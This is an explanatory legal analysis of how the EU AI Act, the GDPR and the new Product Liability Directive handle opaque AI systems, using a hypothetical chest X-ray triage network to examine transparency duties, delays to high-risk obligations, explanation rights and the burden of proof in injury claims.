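The EU's AI Act sets duties that apply before any injury, whereas under British and German law, someone injured by a driverless car can be compensated without anyone finding out why the car made the mistake. The duties fall on companies that make high-risk AI and on the hospitals, banks and other organisations that use it, which the Act calls deployers. The Act became law in August 2024, but lawmakers have since postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest.

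The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives opacity as one reason for the law. Opacity can make it hard to tell whether an employer, for example, has treated an applicant unfairly. The Act doesn't ban opaque systems, however. It places duties on two groups of high-risk AI:

- **AI in regulated products.** This group covers AI that is a product, or a safety component of one, if EU product law requires an outside check before sale. Most diagnostic software belongs here.
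- **Stand-alone systems.** A list in the Act, Annex III, names sensitive uses such as sorting job applications, scoring exams, deciding who gets credit and recognising faces. A maker may conclude that its system poses no significant risk despite being on the list, but it must document its reasons and register the system.

### What the maker must do

Suppose the Act's requirements already apply and a company wants to sell European hospitals the network that gave the woman's chest X-ray a low urgency score. The company first needs a risk management system under the European Commission's *Article 9*. It must identify foreseeable risks, reduce them, and keep revising its analysis as data come in from hospitals. It must also test the network against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", so it can't choose the pass mark after seeing the results. But each company sets its own pass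 mark, so one could require a sensitivity of 90 percent and another 95 percent. The article requires only that the remaining risk be "judged to be acceptable".

CMS's *EU AI Act questions and answers* explains that training and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. This duty is especially useful for an opaque system because people can inspect the data even if they can't interpret the weights. For example, an examiner could count how many training images of collapsed lungs also show a chest drain, which a model might use as a shortcut, but she would have to think of chest drains first.

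Annex IV, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires the technical documentation to describe the system's "general logic", its main design choices and what it is meant to optimise. The company could answer that it trained a standard image network to match radiologists' diagnoses. It would not have to explain any individual score.

The system must also record events automatically while it runs, and companies and deployers must normally keep these logs for at least six months. A good log would include the time, the score and the software version, so that an expert could later run the woman's X-ray through the same network. But the Act details what logs must contain only for certain biometric systems, and a patient might sue long after those six months.

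### Whether the model must be interpretable

*Article 13* of the Act comes closest to requiring an interpretable model. It requires high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately. On a strict reading, a hospital would have to be able to find out why an X-ray got a low score, so no opaque network could comply.

The rest of the article supports a weaker reading. It requires the instructions to describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable", a phrase that would make little sense if every system needed that ability. A hospital can interpret a score without knowing why the system gave it. If the instructions say that 2 percent of patients with a score below 10 have a collapsed lung, the hospital knows what the score means and how far to trust it.

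The duty of human oversight has similar wording. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing a system be able to interpret its output correctly, taking into account the "interpretation tools and methods available". They must also be able to override the system, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* finds that the Act divides responsibility for this bias unevenly between makers and deployers. Awareness of the bias may not help much. In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, visibly wrong heat maps did little to stop clinicians from following a biased model.

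Overseeing individual outputs would be particularly difficult for the X-ray tool, because a radiologist can't tell that a low score is wrong until she opens the image, and the tool's purpose is to let her open low-scoring images later. A better safeguard would be a rule that someone must read every X-ray within four hours, whatever its score. The Act allows this because the maker may specify measures for the hospital to carry out, and the rule works without anyone understanding the network.

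The Act sets no maximum error rate either. *Article 15* requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, and *Recital 74*, an explanatory passage of the Act, adds that this depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art. The European Commission only has to encourage the development of benchmarks. Levy and Perl's complaint is correct. Lawmakers could have required an authority to set a limit for each use, since a single figure could not suit both exam scoring and cancer detection.

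The maker must at least state the system's accuracy in the instructions and, when appropriate, give results for particular groups of patients. That would be an improvement on the American files that Windecker and colleagues read, which often left these figures out. But the instructions go to the hospital, and the maker doesn't have to publish them.

### Who checks the maker's work

Most stand-alone high-risk systems can be sold without an outside check. The European Commission's *Article 43* assigns every category in Annex III except biometrics to "internal control", in which the maker examines its own documentation and declares that the system complies. A company that sells an opaque CV-sorting program can therefore approve both its test results and the standard they must meet. National authorities can inspect the product later, much as American regulators do with cars.

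Makers of biometric systems may also assess their own systems if they have followed harmonised standards. Otherwise they need an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has authorised to assess products. For AI in regulated products, the maker follows the assessment procedure in the relevant product law.

Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, a notified body examines the maker's quality management system and technical documentation. It can obtain the training and test data and demand more tests, and it must run its own if the maker's tests don't satisfy it. It can get access to the trained model only after other reasonable means have failed. This order is sensible for an opaque network, since new tests will usually reveal more than the weights. But an assessor needs to run the model to try thousands of altered images, so makers should allow this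 from the start.

Harmonised standards are meant to turn words such as "appropriate" into procedures that engineers can follow. European standards organisations write them at the Commission's request. Once the Commission publishes a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a maker who follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. Makers may comply in other ways, but then they must prove that their method is good enough.

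The standards are late. The Commission originally wanted them by April 2025, but the first draft, on quality management, was not released for public comment until October 2025, and EU lawmakers still described the work as delayed in July 2026. Once finished, general AI standards may specify how to measure an error rate without setting an acceptable rate for a task such as detecting a collapsed lung. If they do set such limits, a technical committee will have made that policy choice.

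### An AI medical device

The X-ray tool would have to satisfy two laws. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires a notified body to assess most software that informs a diagnosis, and this requirement also makes the tool high-risk under the AI Act. The two assessments run together:

1. The maker gathers clinical evidence that the tool is safe and performs as intended, as device law requires.
2. It adds what the AI Act requires on training data, logs, human oversight and accuracy. It may keep everything in one file and one quality management system.
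3. A notified body audits the company and reviews the file.
4. If the body issues a certificate, the maker applies the CE mark and can sell the tool across the EU.
5. The maker monitors the tool in use and reports serious incidents.

None of these steps requires an explanation of an individual result, and neither did the FDA's review of IDx-DR. The clinical evidence is probably the most important part, and the maker would have to supply it even without the AI Act.

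Device makers therefore complain of duplication. In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices to the part of the Act that leaves most matters to sector law, so the high-risk duties would no longer apply to them directly. The proposal is part of a wider revision of the device rules and does not appear to have become law.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendment adopted in July, made that move for machinery but kept medical devices under the high-risk duties. As a compromise for device makers, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 which AI Act duties can be limited because product law already gives equal or better protection. Notified bodies authorised under device law may also assess AI if authorities have checked that they have the necessary expertise, but they must apply for authorisation under the AI Act by early 2028.

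The complaint about duplication overstates the case for a full exemption. According to the amendment, the AI Act addresses risks such as bias, unpredictable behaviour and lack of transparency, and complements product law without duplicating it. Medical device law requires evidence that a tool works, but has no comparable rules on representative training data or automatic logs. When lawmakers moved machinery out of the AI Act's direct requirements, they ordered the Commission to write corresponding AI requirements into machinery law by August 2028. Without a similar condition for medical devices, patients would lose safeguards that are useful because nobody can explain how the network reaches its outputs.

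### Why the Act mostly leaves cars alone

Cars were already in the part of the Act that machinery has now joined. The Commission must take the high-risk duties into account when it writes new vehicle rules, but carmakers do not have to meet those duties directly or go to a notified body. Vehicles already need type approval, and a second certificate from a different body could have conflicted with it.

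RDW could therefore approve Tesla's driver-assistance system without assessing it under the AI Act, and Tesla had no duty under Article 15 to declare the system's accuracy. The European Parliament and Council expect the vehicle laws to incorporate equivalent requirements "in due course", but set no deadline for cars, although they set one for machinery. The amendment also lets countries allow road tests to check whether an AI system meets those requirements.

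### The delay

The amendment was in force by the end of July 2026, days before the duties for stand-alone systems would have begun.

| Type of high-risk AI | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Lawmakers gave two main reasons for changing the dates: the standards were late, and countries had been slow to set up the authorities and assessment bodies. They argued that keeping the old dates would have raised costs without good reason. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's analysis, also identifies the standards as having been a major obstacle for companies.

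Critics objected to the length and breadth of the delay. In January the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor expressed concern and suggested keeping the original date for some duties, such as transparency. More than a hundred civil society groups had already called the wider package of digital reforms a historic rollback of rights. The two data protection bodies had the better argument, because a company may need a standard to know how to test robustness, but it can keep logs and tell customers its error rate without one.

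The delay also enlarges an exemption for older systems. A maker that lawfully sold even one unit before the new date may keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk duties until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include those in public hospitals, must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. The amendment doesn't specify whether retraining a network counts as a significant change. If it does, makers have a reason to leave a faulty old network alone. Otherwise, they could change most of what the network does and remain exempt.

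### The right to an explanation in the AI Act

The high-risk duties mostly concern makers and deployers, but *Article 86* gives affected people a right to an explanation. A person can ask for one if a deployer relied on a stand-alone high-risk system for a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them, and they believe the decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must describe the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". The right does not cover systems for critical infrastructure.

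This right covers decisions in which a human took part, such as a loan refusal that a bank clerk signed after seeing a score. It doesn't cover medical devices or cars as such, but Annex III includes systems for emergency patient triage. The woman with the collapsed lung could argue that a program that sets the order in which a radiologist reads X-rays is a triage system, at least if she was in the emergency department.

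Under the amendment, Article 86 still applies from 2 August 2026, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk start 16 months later. A bank could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until then. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* lists a duty to tell people when high-risk AI is used in decisions about them, but this duty has also been postponed, so people may not know to ask for an explanation.

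### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already provides a stronger right. It applies when a company makes a significant decision about someone solely by automated means. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment rated her creditworthiness too low. When she asked why, the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet sent her a score that suggested very good credit. The agency said it had given certain personal data equal weight and claimed that any further information was a trade secret.

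The Court held that she had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough, because she could not understand either. The complexity of the calculation did not excuse the company from explaining it. The Court also held that an Austrian rule that generally let trade secrets override the right of access was incompatible with EU law. A company that claims secrecy must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

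The Court also suggested a kind of explanation that an opaque system can provide. A national court could accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result. Suppose a bank's neural network refuses a loan to a woman who earns €2,100 a month and has missed two payments. The bank runs the network again with one fact changed each time:

| Change to her data | Result |
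|---|---|
| None | Refused |
| Income of €2,400 instead of €2,100 | Approved |
| No missed payments instead of two | Approved |
| Ten years at her address instead of three | Refused |

She now knows that a higher income would have got her the loan, and if the bank has recorded her income wrongly, she can have it corrected. The bank can tell her this without understanding the network, but it can also choose which changes to report. If a different postcode would also have led to approval, that could be a sign of ethnic discrimination, and the bank might prefer to mention only her income. Regulators could prevent this by specifying which facts a lender must vary.

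*Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European Consumer Organisation (BEUC), argues that the ruling should also guide the interpretation of Article 86. BEUC wants official guidelines under which explanations would help people identify breaches of the AI Act, such as biased data, poor validation or a lack of human oversight. No court appears to have decided whether Article 86 requires this, and its wording is narrower than BEUC's list, covering the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The proposal would still suit opaque systems well, because a company can describe how it tested a network even if it can't explain why the network produced a result.

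### When the maker has no explanation to give

If nobody knows the reason for a decision, a person cannot obtain it under either law. Under the GDPR, she can still obtain the data the company used and the score it generated, and have errors corrected. She can also usually demand that a human review a fully automated decision, and she can contest it. If the company can't give even a simple account of how it used her data, it has breached the GDPR, and she can complain to the authority or claim compensation for any resulting harm. On a strict reading, such a company could not lawfully let the system decide alone. Few companies are likely to be in that position, since rerunning the system a few times with altered data may be enough to give a simple account.

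Reruns work less well for an X-ray. A hospital could tell the woman that her score would have been higher if certain patches of the image had been brighter, but she could neither correct those patches nor learn much from them. She would also first have to show that the GDPR right applies. The hospital could argue that it doesn't because a radiologist made the diagnosis, and she could respond that the network alone determined how long her X-ray waited.

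The most useful things for her to request would be the score, the software version, the declared accuracy and the hospital's rules for reading low-priority images. A court could order the hospital to produce any of these that her right of access doesn't cover. Even without explaining the score, this information could show that the maker or the hospital had broken a safety rule, which EU liability law can treat as evidence of a defect.

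## The EU Product Liability Directive and the burden of proof

Directive 2024/2853, the new Product Liability Directive, covers products placed on the EU market after 9 December 2026 and replaces a directive from 1985. Both make manufacturers strictly liable for defective products. The new directive also helps people who can't prove a defect because they can't find out how the product works.

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) defines software as a product, whether it runs on a hospital's computers or on the maker's servers. Most American courts still hesitate to treat healthcare software this way. Under the directive, companies that develop AI systems count as manufacturers, and a hospital can too if it builds a network for its own use or substantially modifies someone else's. Contracts can't limit what a manufacturer owes an injured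 person, so a cap like the one in Doctronic's terms of service would have no effect on a claim under the directive.

Older products stay under the 1985 rules unless someone substantially modifies them, which can include retraining a network. Where product safety law has no test of its own, a change is substantial only if it increases the danger or creates a new one, and alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker didn't foresee in its original risk assessment. A maker that planned for updates in that assessment may therefore keep an old product under the old rules for years.

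Suppose that the woman whose X-ray waited two days was in a German hospital, that the maker began selling the tool in 2027, and that she sues the maker.

### Getting the maker's evidence

Under Article 9, she must first present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. Her X-ray, the low score and a doctor's opinion that the delay harmed her would probably be enough, although the directive doesn't define plausibility, as the law firm Jones Day points out in *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. The maker must then disclose the relevant evidence it holds, as far as the court considers necessary and proportionate.

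She should ask for test results by scanner and patient group, complaints from other hospitals, and the software's version history. The maker may also have to compile new documents from information it already has, such as a table of every missed collapse that hospitals have reported.

If the maker objects that its test data are trade secrets, the court can restrict who sees the data or attends the hearings. The maker could also hand over a file of several million weights and claim to have disclosed everything. The court can then require it to present the evidence in an easily understandable form, but can't make it provide an explanation that nobody has.

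Disclosure also covers only existing evidence. If the maker never tested the tool on her hospital's type of scanner, it has no results to hand over, and the directive doesn't clearly let a court order new tests. Article 9 also applies only to the parties to the lawsuit. If she hasn't sued the hospital, she has to rely on national rules to get the other patients' scores it holds.

### When the court must presume a defect or its effect

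Article 10 leaves the burden of proof with the injured person, but in five situations the court must presume part of what that person would otherwise have to prove. The manufacturer may rebut each presumption.

| What the injured person shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The maker failed to disclose evidence under Article 9 | The product is defective |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury | The product is defective |
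| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the injury | The product is defective |
| The product is defective, and such a defect typically causes this kind of injury | The defect caused the injury |
| Despite disclosure, proof is excessively difficult, but a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

If the maker refuses to hand over its complaint records, the court must presume that the tool is defective. Such a rule would have helped the plaintiffs in *Benavides* when Tesla said it couldn't find the crash data. The maker's best defence is that it never had the evidence.

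The presumption for broken safety rules applies, for example, if a product lacks a logging function that the law requires. But the AI Act's logging duty won't apply to medical devices until August 2028. Until then, the woman would need to show a breach of medical device law. The maker could reply that the rule it broke, perhaps on cybersecurity, was not meant to prevent missed diagnoses.

The directive's example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. A network that gave every X-ray the same score would also qualify. A single low score looks like ordinary operation, so the claimant would probably fail to prove an obvious malfunction unless the collapse was so plain on the X-ray that no competent reader could have missed it. Even then, the maker could argue that networks and doctors fail on different images.

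If the patient proves that the tool underrates collapsed lungs, the court must presume that the defect caused her injury, because late treatment is a typical result of that defect. The maker could try to rebut this by proving that the radiologists were so far behind that her image would have waited two days whatever its score. It couldn't reduce what it owes her by blaming the hospital for leaving low-priority images unread, although national law might let it recover some of the money from the hospital.

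**Excessive difficulty.** Recital 48 lists machine learning among the things that can make a case too complex to prove in the usual way, along with causal links that would require a claimant "to explain the inner workings of an AI system". The claimant has to argue that the difficulty exists, but doesn't have to prove it or describe how the network's characteristics create it. She should meet this condition easily if the network is opaque, but showing that a defect is likely is harder.

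Once the court presumes a defect, the maker has to rebut that presumption, and it can't do so by saying that nobody knows why the score was low. It needs evidence that the tool works on patients like her and on the type of scanner used, which is the kind of evidence a careful authority would have demanded before sale.

### How to show that a defect is likely

The directive doesn't define "likely". According to Recital 48, the usual standard of proof often demands a high degree of probability, which would make the right to compensation ineffective in such cases. German judges normally have to be convinced of a fact, so having to show only that it is more likely than not would help a claimant there a great deal. Irish courts already use that standard in civil cases, so the rule helps claimants in Ireland only if "likely" means something less.

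She can't point to a fault inside the network, so her best evidence is the tool's record. Suppose the maker declares a sensitivity of 95 percent, but the hospital finds that the tool gave low scores to 12 of its last 100 patients with a collapsed lung. At the declared sensitivity, the tool would give low scores to about 5, and chance alone would raise that to 12 or more in fewer than 1 in 200 such groups. The tool is therefore probably less safe at this hospital than its maker said.

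The same figures bear on causation. A tool that met its declared rate would still have missed about 5 of the 100, so the defect accounts for roughly 7 of the 12 misses and more likely than not caused hers. If the hospital had instead found 18 misses in 200 patients, that would still suggest a defect. But about 10 of the 18 would have happened without it, and the maker could use that to rebut the presumption that the defect caused hers. The directive doesn't specify how a court should treat such probabilities.

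Many claimants won't have enough cases. If a hospital takes 2,000 chest X-rays a year and one in a hundred shows a collapsed lung, it needs five years to collect 100 patients with the condition, and the maker may have retrained the network several times by then. A claimant would need records from other hospitals using the same version, so the maker's complaint file is the most useful evidence she can obtain under Article 9.

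A claimant may also benefit from someone else's lawsuit, because a court can find a product defective without examining it if another product in the same production series has already been proven defective. The European Court of Justice accepted this reasoning for pacemakers and implanted defibrillators in 2015. The reasoning should suit software well because the copies are identical, but a maker could argue that the earlier defect appeared only with a different scanner. EU countries must publish final appeal judgments under the directive, so later claimants will be able to find them.

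### Whether one miss is a defect

Now suppose the hospital finds only 5 misses in 100, as declared, and the woman is one of the 5. Article 7 keeps the European test that a product must be as safe as people are entitled to expect, and adds that it must provide any safety the law requires. The test is based on the expectations of the public at large rather than the woman's own.

Several passages in the directive favour her. A warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, so the maker can't avoid liability by stating the tool's error rate on the label. The court must also consider whether a product meant to prevent damage, such as a smoke alarm, failed to do so, and a tool that finds urgent cases is arguably such a product. A maker that designs a product able to "develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The maker can answer that nobody is entitled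 to expect a perfect diagnostic test, that radiologists miss collapsed lungs too, and that a later version that would have caught her case doesn't by itself prove the earlier one defective.

Two English decisions under the 1985 rules show how differently courts can treat a known risk. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. Doctors knew that a small share of donated blood carried the virus, but couldn't tell which bags. The High Court held that the infected blood was defective because the public expected clean blood and had not accepted the risk. In *Gee v DePuy* (2018), patients had needed new operations after their metal hip implants shed debris. The same court ruled for the manufacturer because every artificial hip wears and the patients hadn't proved that this model failed significantly more often than comparable ones.

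A missed diagnosis is more like the hip cases than the infected blood case. An infected bag of blood differs from a clean one, but the same network that missed the woman's diagnosis also made the correct ones. A court would therefore probably compare the tool's error rate with those of radiologists and rival products. If the tool was as good as these, she would lose. If rival products missed one patient in 50, the maker should not escape liability by stating on the label that its tool misses one in 20.

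Lawmakers could have made the maker compensate every patient injured by a miss. Suppose hospitals use the tool on 100,000 X-rays a year, 1,000 of them from patients with a collapsed lung. It misses 50, and five of those patients suffer injuries worth €100,000 each. Compensating them would add €5 to the cost of each X-ray. Courts would not have to decide whether the tool was defective, but the maker would also have to pay for missing collapsed lungs that no radiologist would have caught. Under the directive, patients bear their own losses if the tool that injured them was as safe as people are entitled to expect.

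### Defects that nobody could have discovered

A maker can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it sold the product. Article 11 removes this defence when the defect lies in software the maker still controls, or results from the lack of an update needed for safety. If the hospital replaces its scanners and the network's accuracy falls, a maker that can still send updates will find it hard to blame the new scanners.

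The development risk defence is more useful to makers of opaque systems. The maker avoids liability if it proves that no one could have discovered the defect using the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge accessible at the time. Its own ignorance is not enough. The relevant period continues after the sale while the product remains under the maker's control, so complaints from other hospitals could rule out the defence for later injuries.

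The maker would argue, correctly, that nobody could have predicted a low score for this particular image, but the defect is the tool's poor performance on a group of patients, which a test on those patients would have revealed. Researchers have also published many examples of networks that rely on misleading clues or do worse at new hospitals, as Sourget and colleagues' X-ray networks did. The English blood case supports the woman, because the court rejected the same defence on the ground that doctors knew about the virus, even though they couldn't identify the infected bags.

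The maker's arguments can also conflict. If it says that her case fell within the 5 percent miss rate it had always disclosed, it can hardly also claim that nobody could have known about such misses. It could still argue that she belonged to an unusual group whose much higher miss rate no study had found. The defence is strongest for very rare faults. By the 3/n rule, ruling out a fault that affects one patient in 100,000 requires testing about 300,000 patients, and a court would have to decide whether a fault counts as discoverable if finding it takes a test that large.

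### What the directive leaves out

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used only for work, and loss of private data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, discrimination or breaches of privacy. Someone whom a bank's network wrongly refuses a loan can't claim under it, nor can someone whom a CV-sorting program rejects because of his ethnic background, though other laws may help them. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. The directive wouldn't change that, because the customers lose only money.

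Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for products that someone has put on the market or into use. Harm that an AI system causes while its developer is still testing it may therefore fall outside the directive. The directive also does not cover ordinary carelessness by users. If a hospital used the X-ray tool on children even though the instructions excluded them, an injured child would have to sue the hospital under national negligence law.

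### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI and presume a breach of duty if they refused. It would also have made causation easier to prove. A claimant would have had to show that the defendant had broken a duty meant to prevent the harm, that the breach had probably influenced the AI's output, and that the output had caused the injury. The court could then have presumed the link between the breach and the output.

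The child's family could have shown that the hospital ignored the instructions, that the network was probably less reliable on children, and that the low score delayed treatment. They would not have had to prove that the same network would have given an adult a higher score. The proposal could also have helped with claims for discrimination and financial loss where national law already allowed compensation. According to Baker McKenzie, such claims now depend on each country's own law.

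The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", as Euronews (2025) reported. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive* dates the formal withdrawal to 6 October. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told members of the European Parliament that countries implement directives in different ways, and that the EU should fully implement the AI Act before proposing more rules. Her first reason also applies to the Product Liability Directive, which the Commission still went ahead with.

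Parliament was divided on the proposal. Its internal market committee rejected it as premature by 32 votes to 15 in May 2025, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability “premature” and “superfluous”*. A liberal member had said stakeholders knew of no case that existing law wouldn't cover. Axel Voss, the German conservative in charge of the proposal in the legal affairs committee, told Euronews that dropping it would leave a patchwork of 27 national systems and benefit only the largest companies. His committee nevertheless decided in December not to challenge the withdrawal in court.

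### The October 2026 debate

Parliament took up the argument again on 22 October 2026, in a debate on global AI rules. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and urged the Commission to bring the law back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house, for which nobody would hesitate to hold the manufacturer liable. She wants a liability law that also covers the testing and development of AI.

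The Product Liability Directive already treats an AI system that injures someone like a defective charger, so her comparison is weaker than it sounds. Her point about testing is better, since the directive doesn't cover testing. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act, made another good argument in an interview that month: fines under the Act can punish a company but don't compensate its victims, who still have to prove fault and causation (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*).

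Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act, parts of which aren't yet in force, and that European developers are falling behind American and Chinese ones. The concern about competitiveness is legitimate, but the AI Act is a poor answer to a question about compensation because it provides none. Jozef Síkela, speaking for the Commission, said it had supported the proposal but met "a big reluctance" from national governments. He added that the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive cover certain aspects of liability. Unless those governments change their minds, a revived proposal would probably stall again.

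Supporters of a new liability law would have a stronger case if they proposed a narrower one. Injured patients can now use the Product Liability Directive against makers, so a new law could concentrate on careless users, financial loss, discrimination and harm during testing. A 2024 study for Parliament instead recommended a broader law, a regulation on liability for all software. A regulation applies directly in every EU country, which would meet Virkkunen's objection.

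### National laws, and Britain's review

EU countries must write the Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. By mid-August, only Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had done so, and eight others had published bills, according to the law firm Covington's blog, Inside Privacy. The German parliament passed its law on 8 October. Austria still had no government bill on 4 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). A directive doesn't by itself create claims between private parties, so an Austrian patient would have to ask a court to interpret the old law in line with the new rules as far as possible, or sue the state for missing the deadline.

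Countries may not make the rules stricter or looser except where the directive allows it, but differences are already appearing. According to Jones Day, Sweden's draft treats the presumptions as a reversal of the burden of proof in practice, although the directive's stated aim was to avoid one (Recital 48). Denmark's bill expressly lets courts order a defendant to compile new documents. Finland's bill limits such orders to the way a party presents existing evidence and rules out fines for refusing, so the woman might not get her table of missed collapses there.

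The claimant would also be better off in Finland because its bill has no development risk defence. Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and at least six other countries have chosen to keep the defence, some with exceptions. If a court found that nobody could have discovered the network's defect, the maker would have to pay her in Finland but not in Germany.

Britain left the EU before the directive existed and still applies the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which is based on the 1985 rules. The Act defines a product as goods or electricity, and it is unclear whether software sold on its own qualifies. In 2025 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, announced a review of the Act that would consider digital products and AI. Until Parliament changes the law, a patient injured by an X-ray network in London, unlike a cyclist hit by an approved driverless taxi, will have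 to prove a defect. She will have to do so without the directive's presumptions, and might first have to persuade the court that the network is a product.
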